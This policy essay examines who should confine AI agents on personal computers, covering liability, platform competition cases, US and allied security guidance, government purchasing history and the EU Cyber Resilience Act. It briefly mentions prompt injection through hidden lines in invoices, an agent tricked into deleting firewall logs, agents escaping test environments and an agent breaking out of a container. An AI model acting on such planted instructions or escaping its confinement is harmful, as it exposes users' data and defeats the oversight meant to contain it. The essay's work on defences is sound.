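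How well this works depends on how courts divide the cost. In an invented example, the model developer could prevent €6 million of the damage agents cause each year by spending €2 million on better training. If the vendor pays for all the damage, the developer has no financial reason to do the training. If the developer bears half, the training saves it €3 million and is worth doing. If it bears a quarter, the training saves it only €1.5 million, which is less than it costs. In this example, the training is worth its cost to the developer only if it bears more than a third of the damage.

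A product's maker can agree by contract to waive its right of recourse against a small company that supplied a defective software component. Anthropic and OpenAI are far too large to qualify, but such a waiver could protect the small suppliers of an agent's add-ons.

The larger weakness is that joint liability under the directive applies only to damage the directive covers. It gives developers little incentive to prevent leaks, lost money or the deletion of business records, which are some of the most likely accidents with office agents. Developers have other reasons to take care, including their reputation and the AI Act's fines. Anthropic, for instance, added an automated check on risky actions to Claude Code even though it already had a sandbox. But Anthropic had built that sandbox itself, so the example is weak evidence of what developers would do if vendors supplied one.

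The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and argues for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen are divided over whether to revive such rules. Without such rules, a law imposing a vendor duty would need its own clause stating that a vendor's compliance doesn't reduce anyone else's liability.

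## The power a duty would give to platform owners

A law requiring Microsoft, Apple and Google to confine agents would also give them influence over which agents people use, and all three sell their own. If the accountant were choosing between OpenClaw and Microsoft's Copilot, Microsoft would set the limits for both. Competition authorities have dealt with similar conflicts for about twenty years, so there is some evidence of how this power works in practice.

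### How a boundary could favour its owner

Microsoft could harm OpenClaw without banning it. It could treat Copilot as part of Windows and let it read the accountant's folders without asking, while OpenClaw had to ask each time. If a job in OpenClaw triggered five permission prompts, and one user in ten gave up at each, only 59% of users (0.9<sup>5</sup>) would finish the job. Copilot would lose no users to prompts, even if it were the worse agent.

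Delay could do similar damage. If OpenClaw's developers wanted a permission that Windows containers didn't yet offer, they would have to describe the new feature that needed it to Microsoft and wait. Microsoft might, for ordinary reasons, take six months to add the permission, and by then Copilot might have the feature too.

Microsoft could defend both practices on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to check whether its reasons were sound. It knows more than anyone else about its system's flaws and can't safely publish all of them. A security concern may also be real and still benefit Microsoft, because a rival may need a permission that is dangerous to grant.

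Vendors have some incentive to treat rivals well, because a system with good programs is worth more. Microsoft's David Weston acknowledged in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that the company competes with other security firms, but said it was in Microsoft's interest "to make them successful". That incentive is probably weaker for agents, because a rival's agent could become the main thing people use on their computers, while an antivirus program doesn't replace Windows.

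### Security firms and the Windows kernel

In 2006 Microsoft was preparing Windows Vista, whose 64-bit versions stopped other companies' software from modifying the kernel. Antivirus makers used such modifications to catch malicious programs, and Microsoft had just started selling antivirus software itself. Symantec and other security firms complained publicly and to European competition officials, as Stratechery recounts. Before the launch, Microsoft agreed to build interfaces that would give rivals the kernel access they needed. No authority ruled on whether the original design broke competition law.

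Microsoft made a broader promise in December 2009, while settling a separate case about its web browser. In its *Public Undertaking* (2009), it agreed to document every Windows interface that its own security products used and to let rival security products use it too. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could leave it out of the public documentation but still had to license it to security firms, royalty-free and on fair terms. SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* (2009) explains that the undertaking was informal as far as the Commission was concerned, though other companies could enforce it privately. The browser commitments, by contrast, were legally binding.

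On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software ran partly in the kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine. The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group, cites an estimate of $5 billion in damages. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed the 2009 agreement for preventing the company from securing Windows more tightly, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft blames EU rules for its inability to lock down Windows*. Apple had closed its kernel to outside software in 2020, according to Techstrong.it.

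The text of the undertaking gives Microsoft's explanation little support. It required equal access but not access to the kernel, so Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered everyone the same replacement. It could also have ended the undertaking from December 2019 by giving a year's notice. But Microsoft had reason to be cautious, because closing the kernel before a replacement existed would have crippled its rivals' products and probably brought the complaints back.

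After meeting with security firms and government officials in September 2024, Microsoft built the replacement, a set of interfaces that let security products watch and block activity from outside the kernel. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires Microsoft's partners to release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test how they respond to incidents. Weston told CRN that companies that can't meet these requirements don't get access. The conditions are sensible after an outage like CrowdStrike's, but they also let Microsoft decide which competitors qualify.

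The new interfaces became generally available on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight companies, including Microsoft, that will adopt them. Sophos and Bitdefender plan to start in 2026, and a preview of Microsoft Defender is due in early 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the move is only partial. CrowdStrike says it will use the interfaces to add to its kernel protection. Microsoft has shown that a vendor can tighten security without shutting out rivals if it builds a good alternative to kernel access and uses it too, although this took more than two years and the rivals' help.

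### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone apps to ask permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. Advertisers and publishers alleged that Apple had exempted itself. Apple's definition of tracking covers combining data from different companies, so Apple could use its own App Store data to choose advertisements without showing the same prompt.

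France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over the prompt that asks users whether an app may track them. The authority didn't object to the aim of protecting privacy, but found that Apple's way of pursuing it was neither necessary nor proportionate. The prompt didn't satisfy European data protection law, so publishers had to show a second one. Users therefore had to accept tracking twice, but could refuse it once. The authority found that this hurt small publishers most, because they depend on data from other companies. It didn't order a particular redesign.

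Italy's authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple about €98.6 million. It held that Apple could have protected users just as well with a single request. Germany's authority objected that Apple treated itself differently from others, and Apple offered to use neutral prompts with closely matching wording and design for both.

These authorities objected to the number of prompts, their wording and who had to show them, but none objected to the operating system enforcing a user's refusal. A confinement law could specify the boundary perfectly and still leave Microsoft or Apple free to favour its own agent through these details of the prompts.

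### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies recognise a browser from site to site. It planned to replace them with tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Rival advertising companies feared losing data that Google could still collect from people logged in to its services. They also objected that Google, the largest seller of online advertising, would design the tools they had to use instead.

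The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Google promised not to design the tools to favour its own advertising business, to limit its use of personal data and to pay for an independent monitor. It also had to give the CMA at least 60 days' notice before removing the cookies, and to wait if the CMA still had concerns.

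Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies in July 2024. The CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025, and Google retired most of the replacement tools. Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default, while Safari and Firefox block most of them. The CMA was only partly responsible for the failure, since technical problems and resistance from advertisers also contributed. But if a regulator made Microsoft wait for every competition dispute to end before turning on confinement, it might likewise protect OpenClaw's market share while leaving the accountant's files exposed. It would be better to let Microsoft introduce the basic boundary first and correct unfair terms afterwards.

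### Equal access under the Digital Markets Act

Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU no longer has to prove abuse before imposing duties on gatekeepers, which are very large platforms that the European Commission designates. The designated operating systems are Windows, Android, iOS and iPadOS, but not macOS. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies, free of charge, the same access to system features as their own services have.

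The article has an exception for "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" that protect the integrity of the system, if the gatekeeper can justify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's decisions, notes that the Commission read this exception narrowly in an earlier decision about Apple. The Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy in general, and held that a gatekeeper can't restrict other companies merely because it doesn't trust them.

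On that reading, Microsoft might not be able to justify confining only rivals' agents, since a rule that protects the accountant's photographs doesn't protect the integrity of Windows. If Microsoft put Copilot under the same limits, it would hardly need the exception, because rivals are entitled only to what Copilot has. A European law that required confinement by default would also have to be reconciled with Article 6(4), on installing outside apps, which allows extra security settings only if they are "other than default settings".

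The Commission applied Article 6(7) to AI assistants in a proceeding it opened in January 2026. It found that Google reserved many important Android features, such as acting in other apps and starting by voice, almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. On July 16 it ordered Google to open 11 features to rivals. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets August 1, 2027 as the deadline for most of them. Google must also offer rivals any addition to these features as soon as its own services have it, and can't impose cumbersome settings or extra steps on rivals' users.

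Google may require rival assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before they can use five of the features, including operating other apps on a virtual screen and reading data that apps have stored on the phone. Google and independent certifiers will assess applicants and must make each decision within four weeks. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant is causing serious and immediate harm.

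Google objects that the order gives outsiders deep access that bypasses security protections, and it warned of a catastrophe, according to Siddiqui's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, had proposed opening ordinary app-level access to everyone but deep access only to companies with a security certificate. The final decision resembles that compromise. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, defended the draft order, arguing that an assistant can't compete without these access points.

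*Keeping the Gate* makes the opposite complaint to Google's, that the five restricted features are the ones rivals need most and Google will help decide who gets them. Some criteria are also hard to measure, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". An outside researcher can test whether a documented interface works, but not whether Google judged a competitor's hardening fairly.

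Standard confinement could reduce this power. If Android itself limited an assistant to the apps its user had chosen for a job, Google would have less reason to vet the assistant's maker. Some vetting would remain reasonable, because an assistant with permission to send messages can send the wrong ones. The decision's practical effects are still unknown. According to Digital Policy Alert, Google asked the EU's General Court on September 28 to annul the decision. Rivals can't apply for certification until May 2027.

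### The owner's right to run software

Platform owners' power also worries people who don't sell agents. The Free Software Foundation campaigns for users' control of their computers, and the first freedom in its definition of free software is the freedom to run a program as one wishes, for any purpose. Many people outside the free software movement expect the same freedom on a laptop they have bought.

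Of the three possible duties, only a duty to enforce would take away this freedom. Suppose a student writes a thirty-line Python script that sends questions to a model and runs the commands it returns. Since Windows can't reliably detect agents, Microsoft would have to confine every program it hadn't approved, and the student would need Microsoft's approval to run the script with full rights.

An owner with administrator rights can usually turn off a security check or start a different operating system. If the law required a restriction that owners could not bypass, Microsoft would also have to take away some of those rights, as Apple does on the iPhone.

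Microsoft's history shows how much an override can depend on the vendor's goodwill. With Windows 8 in 2012, it required new computers to check the signature on the software that starts them, a feature called Secure Boot. It made manufacturers of ordinary PCs let owners switch the check off, but forbade this on tablets with ARM processors. With Windows 10, it let PC manufacturers decide whether owners could switch it off. In August 2025, Google announced that Android phones would install apps only from developers who had verified their identity, even if the apps came from outside its store. After protests, it promised experienced users a way around the rule.

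The best argument for enforcement is that agents can harm people other than the owner. Enforcement wouldn't have helped the stranger at the gym, but it could protect the accountant's clients, who never agreed to have their tax papers exposed. But an employer can already impose confinement on staff computers, and a regulator could require it of firms that hold sensitive data, without enforcing it on every laptop in the country.

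An override needs protection, because an agent that can click and type might use it to switch off its own limits. Windows can already show administrator prompts on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't operate. A similar screen would let the accountant lift the limits but prevent OpenClaw from doing so, unless OpenClaw already had administrator rights.

### Conditions that would limit the power

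These cases suggest five conditions for a vendor duty. Each addresses a particular abuse but leaves a problem that lawmakers would have to solve through other rules or accept.

| Condition | What it would prevent | What it would not cure |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own agents use the same documented interface, limits and prompts as everyone else's | Copilot reads a folder silently while OpenClaw has to ask | The vendor may already hold the user's data on its servers |
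| Every agent maker gets new permissions on the same day | The vendor's agent gets a head start | The vendor still designs permissions with its own products in mind |
| Basic confinement needs no approval, and deeper access has published tests and a deadline | The vendor stalls a competitor's application | Small agent makers may struggle to pay for the tests |
| An independent body can see confidential evidence and overturn refusals and suspensions | The vendor uses security as a pretext | Experts may honestly disagree, and a review takes time |
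| The owner or administrator can lift the boundary | The vendor has a veto over what people run | A fraudster can talk an owner into lifting it |

The first condition matters most, but it leaves a large gap. If the accountant's mailbox is with Microsoft, Copilot can read the mail inside Microsoft's data centre without crossing the laptop's boundary. OpenClaw runs on the laptop, so it has to request a network connection and a password. Copilot would therefore have an advantage even though both agents faced identical limits on the laptop. Apple benefited similarly from the App Store data that its tracking prompt didn't cover.

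Equal confinement also would not affect which agent comes with the computer. In *Google Android* (July 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over practices that included agreements with phone makers to pre-install Google's apps. If Copilot is on every new laptop, many people will never try a competitor, even one confined on the same terms.

Equal treatment can also make everyone less safe. CrowdStrike had the deep access that competition policy had encouraged, and its mistake crashed millions of machines. The Internet Governance Project describes this as a trade-off between security and ease of market entry. A vendor can satisfy the first condition either by giving OpenClaw all the access Copilot has or by holding Copilot to OpenClaw's limits. The law should favour the second option, at least for access to the whole disk, even though it would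 make Copilot less convenient.

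## Pledges, official guidance and government purchasing

A government that isn't ready to legislate such conditions can still press vendors to act. It can persuade them to sign a public pledge, issue its own guidance, or refuse to buy systems that lack the security features it wants. The United States has tried all three to improve computer security, in one case nearly forty years ago, so there is some record of what they achieve.

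### Secure by design

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published principles for software makers, together with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. They called the approach secure by design, meaning that the makers of technology, not its users, should carry the main burden of making it safe. That October, joined by agencies from more countries, they published a revised version asking makers to take responsibility for how secure their customers are in practice, to be open about flaws, and to put senior executives in charge of the work.

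The agencies also wanted products to be secure by default, meaning safe as delivered and at no extra charge. Software companies often publish a "hardening guide" on how to make a product safer after installing it. CISA and its partners wanted makers to ship the hardened version and instead publish a "loosening guide" explaining what a customer risks by relaxing each setting. They also urged makers to put security ahead of compatibility with old software. Compatibility problems had kept sandboxes off most laptops.

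Applied to agents, these principles favour a duty to confine them by default. Windows now provides a container, but somebody has to request it, which leaves the accountant with something closer to the hardening guide. Under secure by default, OpenClaw would start confined, and Windows would show a warning explaining the danger of giving it access to the whole disk.

CISA addressed its secure by design principles to every software maker. That includes Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers, and each could read the principles as a reason to build the confinement boundary itself. The principles are a good argument against leaving that work to users, but they don't settle which company should do it.

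### The 2024 pledge

CISA turned the principles into a voluntary pledge in May 2024. Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, and hundreds had signed by early 2025. Each promised to work towards seven goals within a year, and to show measurable progress:

- more use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password)
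- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security updates
- a published policy that lets outsiders report flaws safely
- accurate public records of flaws
- better ways for customers to find evidence of a break-in

None of the pledge's goals concerned what a running program may do with its user's files. The pledge also covered only business software, though companies could choose to report on consumer products. A vendor could therefore have met every goal without changing how an agent runs on a home laptop.

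Some signatories reported improvements. Amazon said its cloud customers had turned on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. Microsoft began publishing records of critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to install anything. Google reported that memory-handling errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

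These results are hard to attribute to the pledge. Amazon had announced its new login rule in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, and Google had been rewriting parts of Android in safer programming languages for years. Companies also chose their own measures, and CISA did not audit their reports or penalise those that fell short. The pledge probably sped up some work and gave security staff an argument to use with their managers, but it mostly recorded what willing companies were already doing.

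Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who built and led the programme, left CISA in April 2025. They now want to develop the work further from outside government, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts in October, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). An outside organisation can recruit signatories and publish comparisons, but it can't offer signatories the approval of a government that is also a customer.

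A pledge on agent confinement would need only a few signatures, from Microsoft, Apple, Google and the main Linux distributors. Microsoft could sign at once, because it has already built MXC. Apple would have the most work to do on the Mac and so the most reason to decline, and a pledge doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed it.

### What NIST has started

Official work on agents began in earnest on February 17, 2026, when NIST launched an initiative on agent standards. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives two motives, public trust and American dominance of the technology. NIST wants industry to lead. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will host technical meetings, look for gaps, produce voluntary guidelines and do research, including security evaluations that could help consumers compare products.

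The NIST initiative is for companies and open-source projects that write standards and protocols for agents. Operating system vendors may take part, but NIST hasn't asked them as a group to build anything. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often shape purchasing standards and the expectations of supervisors in regulated industries, so it advised institutions to engage early. Microsoft and Apple can do the same, and they have more staff for this work than OpenClaw does.

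So far the published work has mostly been preliminary. In late October NIST released Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. An operating system could more easily recognise an agent and confine it by default if the agent's maker chose to give it its own identity. In November NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until December 18.

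### The Five Eyes guidance

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, and it has no legal force.

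The agencies mainly advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. CyberScoop reports that they want a system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They also want organisations to treat agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity. They list secure by design among the proven principles of that field, so the idea has outlasted CISA's own secure-by-design programme.

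One of their examples shows why an agent's access matters. A company lets an agent install security updates on its computers and gives it permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious employee tells it to apply an update and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both. It has become a confused deputy, because it used its own permissions to delete logs that the employee had no right to delete. The agent needed permission to change programs but not to delete firewall logs, and an operating system can enforce that difference without understanding the request.

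An accountant who followed the guidance would probably keep OpenClaw away from clients' records altogether, because tax papers are sensitive. That was sound advice in May 2026, when Microsoft hadn't yet previewed its containers. But many people won't follow it in the long term, because they would have to give up much of what they want agents for.

The guidance addresses vendors of agents, not vendors of operating systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes the best practices as help for "agentic AI developers, vendors and operators". That audience includes Microsoft as the seller of Copilot, but not as the maker of the operating system on which OpenClaw runs.

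### The October practices and "super intelligence"

After the summer's escapes from test environments, NIST, the NSA and CISA together wrote ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not a system smarter than all humans. The US government now prefers this term, and NIST's AI centre has changed its name to match.

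The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit deployers. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, preparing for incidents, watching for unexpected activity, and telling the government and anyone affected. They warn organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They also caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model. Johnson reports that the president of the evaluation group METR had just told Congress that leading companies did almost exactly this.

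The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If OpenClaw removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list on its own initiative, that could count. Prompt injection falls outside the main definition, because the agencies treat an action as instructed even when the instruction is a hidden line in an invoice telling the agent to send out the client list. The distinction makes sense for laboratories studying models that break rules unprompted. But a rule on confinement shouldn't borrow this definition, because the two cases are equally bad for an accountant and the same boundary would help with both.

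NIST's next steps are consistent with its practices. In November it published a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes among future tasks clarifying responsibilities across "model developers, deployers, and users". Operating system vendors are not among the parties named there.

### Australia and Canada

On November 12, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test agents' hacking abilities or their use in cyber defence. It recommends contained tests, limited permissions and human oversight. It expressly excludes systems where agents do everyday work, so it does not apply to the accountant's laptop.

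Canada's latest text, guidance on containing agents published by its national AI safety institute, comes closest to the subject. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, wrote it. University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook for keeping agents from causing harm beyond their tasks, and says organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, likewise describes it as advice on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that government staff use agents for narrow internal tasks with clear boundaries and limited permissions, and leaves consequential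 decisions to public servants.

Nearly all of these texts advise organisations to limit an agent's access, but none addresses its advice to operating system vendors. A large ministry can hire engineers to build a boundary, whereas a self-employed accountant can limit access only if the operating system or the agent provides a way to do so. The guidance therefore strengthens the case that confinement is good practice, but leaves open who must provide it.

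The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) has a section called "AI Secure by Demand" and an appendix of security questions for AI vendors. Under secure by demand, the buyer's counterpart to secure by design, customers ask about security before they pay. A government could put similar questions to its laptop suppliers and refuse to buy if it found the answers unsatisfactory.

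### C2 by 1992

The United States tried this with operating systems in the 1980s. The Defense Department's Orange Book, named after the colour of its cover, set out criteria for judging how well a system protected information. Ratings ran from D, for systems that failed to qualify for anything higher, up to A1. A system rated C2 had to identify each user, let users control who could open their files, record security-related actions, and stop one user from recovering data that another had left in memory or on disk.

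A 1987 national policy, known in the industry as "C2 by '92", gave federal agencies five years to bring this level of protection to computers that handled classified or sensitive information for users with different access rights.

The date passed with little change in most offices. The typical office PC in 1992 ran DOS or Windows 3.1, which had no real protection between users and could not have earned the rating, but agencies kept buying such PCs. The policy arguably did not cover a PC with one user, and agencies could make exceptions for the rest. Staff also wanted the same word processors and spreadsheets as everyone else, which ran on DOS and Windows.

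Evaluation also commonly took years, because a centre within the NSA examined each product in detail. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in 1994, and it received its C2 rating in 1995, but only for a computer without a network connection. Windows NT 4.0 came out in 1996 and was rated in late 1999, shortly before its successor went on sale. An agency that insisted on a rated product would have had to buy an old one, and a company that delayed sales until its product was rated would have lost customers to competitors that sold unrated products.

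Vendors could accept this because government purchases were a small share of their market. The US government had been a dominant customer when computers were room-sized, but by 1992 it bought only a small part of the world's PCs. Government's share is no larger today. A government that had four million laptops and replaced a quarter of them each year would buy one million of the roughly 250 million PCs sold worldwide, or 0.4%.

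The policy did have some success, though. Microsoft designed Windows NT so that it could earn a C2 rating, with separate accounts, access lists for files and a security log. Windows still has all of these. But for years Microsoft included them only in its business line, and the versions it sold to households, Windows 95, 98 and Me, lacked them. Home users got them with Windows XP in 2001, nine years after the government's deadline. If Microsoft's containers took as long to reach home users, the accountant wouldn't get them until the mid-2030s.

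C2 also shows that a requirement can succeed and later become inadequate. Buyers in 1987 were worried about colleagues who shared a computer, so they asked for systems that protect users from each other. Confining an agent means limiting what a program can do with its user's rights. OpenClaw runs with the accountant's rights, so a system that met C2 in full would still let it open the family photographs.

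### The Federal Desktop Core Configuration

The next large attempt required much less. In March 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, told them to adopt standard security settings for Windows XP and Vista by February 1, 2008. The several hundred settings became known as the Federal Desktop Core Configuration. The Air Force had already worked out a standard configuration with Microsoft for hundreds of thousands of its machines, so OMB knew the idea could work at scale.

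Microsoft had little to build, because Windows already had the settings and the government only chose stricter values. Agencies could compare a computer's settings with the list automatically, using scanning tools validated under a NIST programme, so the government didn't need a team of experts to spend years on each product. A failed check identified a particular setting to correct.

OMB also tried to change the programs that ran on these computers. In June 2007 it recommended that contracts require suppliers to certify that their software worked correctly with the standard settings and that ordinary programs ran without administrator rights. This recommendation is the part most relevant to agents. At the time many Windows programs worked properly only for administrators, so agencies had given staff far more power than their jobs needed. Under the clause, suppliers who wanted the sale had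 to adapt their software.

Compliance was nonetheless patchy. In 2010, two years after the deadline, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 major agencies had applied every setting on every relevant computer. The settings broke some old programs, so agencies deviated from them to keep those programs running. Some agencies also hadn't put the required wording into their contracts.

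I would still rank it above "C2 by '92" on results per year of effort, since it tightened security on many real machines within about three years. It did less for people outside government, because Microsoft didn't have to ship the strict settings to the public and most people never knew they existed. More programs did learn to run without administrator rights in those years, but Windows Vista's prompts were also pushing developers to make that change, so it's hard to say how much credit the contracts deserve.

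### Software attestations

After a series of serious break-ins through commercial software, OMB tried to change how companies write it. A September 2022 memorandum told agencies to use software only if its producer attested to following secure development practices from NIST, such as protecting the computers that assemble the final product and checking code for flaws. A second memorandum in June 2023 postponed the deadlines, partly because the standard attestation form wasn't ready. CISA and OMB released the form in March 2024, and agencies were to collect it for critical software by that June and for other covered software by September.

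A company's chief executive, or someone authorized to act for the company, signed the form. Usually nobody else checked it. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could describe what it did instead and submit a plan for closing the gap, and agencies could ask OMB for extensions or waivers. A false statement could lead to a fraud case, which gave company lawyers a reason to question engineers closely. Beyond that, there is little public evidence that products changed.

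Part of the trouble was that the form covered how a company developed its software, not what the software allowed. A vendor could truthfully attest to every item and still sell an operating system that gives each agent its user's full rights.

President Biden tried to strengthen the scheme in January 2025 with an order that would have made producers submit evidence for CISA to check. President Trump removed those provisions in June. On January 23, 2026, a new OMB memorandum withdrew the two earlier ones on the grounds that they were burdensome and unproven and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each decides for itself what assurance it needs. The general requirement, which a memorandum had also created, ended about sixteen months after its final deadline. A vendor that had delayed expensive changes in the hope that a new administration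 would drop the requirement would have guessed correctly.

### A purchase clause for agents

Agent confinement is better suited to purchasing than secure development is, because a buyer can test it. A government could put terms like these in its next contract for laptops:

1. The operating system lets a user or administrator start any agent with a list of the folders it may read, the folders it may change and the network addresses it may reach. Neither the agent nor any program it starts can go beyond the list.
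2. This feature costs nothing extra and works without a separate management service.
3. The vendor publishes what the boundary guarantees, and the system passes a public, automated test of those guarantees before delivery and after each major update.
4. Agents that the government buys, including the vendor's own, do their advertised work inside the boundary and without administrator rights.
5. Agencies confine agents from their first start. Each exception names the agent and the reason, and expires after a year.

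The fourth term copies the best idea from 2007, since it makes agent makers adapt if they want the sale. The third, which relies on an automated test, avoids both the long wait for a C2 rating and the attestations' reliance on an unchecked signature. However, an automated test can show that Windows blocks an attempt to open a forbidden folder, but not that the kernel has no flaw through which a capable agent might escape. The C2 evaluators spent years on that kind of question, so a buyer who wants results within a year has to settle for the test and a promise to fix escapes quickly.

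Exceptions are a more serious danger. macOS would probably fail the first term today, because Seatbelt has no rule for a list of permitted addresses. Apple could fill the gap by supplying a proxy. If it did not, an agency whose designers and scientists use Macs would have to take them away or sign an exception, and the experience of 1992 suggests that most would sign. Each exception would expire after a year, so someone would at least have to ask Apple again.

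The clause might also improve only the government's own laptops. Microsoft could add the feature to the Pro and Enterprise editions and leave the Home edition unchanged, much as it once withheld NT's protections from households. The government could demand the feature in every edition on public sale, but with 0.4% of the market it has little power to insist. The Five Eyes governments, whose agencies already write guidance together, could gain bargaining power by adopting the same clause and test. Together they would be a larger customer, and vendors would have one specification to meet instead of five.

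Agencies could still comply only on paper if their confinement policies are too loose. An agency that wants its new agent to work on the first day might let it read and change the whole Documents folder and connect to any address. The laptop would pass the test and the agent would count as confined under the contract, but a hidden instruction could still make the agent empty the folder. Auditors would have to read a sample of the policies and compare them with the jobs the agents do. That takes more skill than running a scanner, and agencies would need to budget for it when they buy the laptops.

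## Laws that already place duties on operating systems

A product law can set conditions for every copy of an operating system on sale, whereas a purchase clause covers only the computers a government buys. Europe and California already have product laws that cover operating systems, but neither deals with AI agents. The European law sets general security requirements, which are broad enough that lawyers could disagree about whether they include confinement. The California law requires operating systems to perform one small, specific function for other companies' apps.

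### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software that its maker can expect people to connect to a device or network. This includes Windows, smart thermostats and commercial agent programs. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that gives a program away but earns money from it in other ways is still a manufacturer. The Act excludes cars, medical devices and aircraft, which have their own rules.

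The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Rules on the bodies that will assess products began to apply on June 11, 2026, and manufacturers' reporting duties on September 11. The security requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market before that date are exempt from these requirements unless their makers modify them substantially, but Microsoft adds features to Windows so often that it probably couldn't rely on the exemption for long. The European Union's law database marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated text still has the original publication date, which suggests that the changes corrected the wording and did not add duties.

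Since September, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in one of their products. If a stranger's hidden instruction led OpenClaw to break out of a Windows container through a flaw in Windows, Microsoft would probably have to report the flaw. If the agent broke out on its own, it is doubtful that there would be a malicious actor, though manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. If OpenClaw deleted the accountant's photographs using the accountant's own access rights, there would be no flaw in Windows to report.

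Under Annex I, every product must have a level of security that suits its risks. The manufacturer must assess those risks, taking into account the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable uses. It must then meet whichever of thirteen specific requirements apply to the product. The ones that matter most for confinement concern secure default settings, protection from unauthorised access, data integrity, a limited attack surface (the parts of a product that an attacker can reach) and a reduced impact of incidents.

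### Who checks the product

Most manufacturers can assess their own products and declare that they comply. The Act sets stricter procedures for "important" products, which it divides into two classes. Class I includes operating systems, browsers, password managers and antivirus programs. Class II includes firewalls, hypervisors and container runtimes (the software that starts and manages containers). General-purpose agents are in neither class, so the maker of a commercial agent would normally assess its own product.

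The manufacturer of a Class I product may also assess its own product if it follows an approved standard or certification scheme that covers the requirements. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the product or the company's quality system. Class II products normally need an outside assessment whatever standard their manufacturers follow. Manufacturers of open-source products in either class can still assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

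The Act classifies a product by its core function, so Microsoft could assess a container for agents itself, as part of Windows. But a start-up that sold a similar container as a separate, closed-source product might have to pay an outside assessor.

A manufacturer that violates the essential requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €200 billion, the maximum would be €5 billion. National authorities can also order a product off the market.

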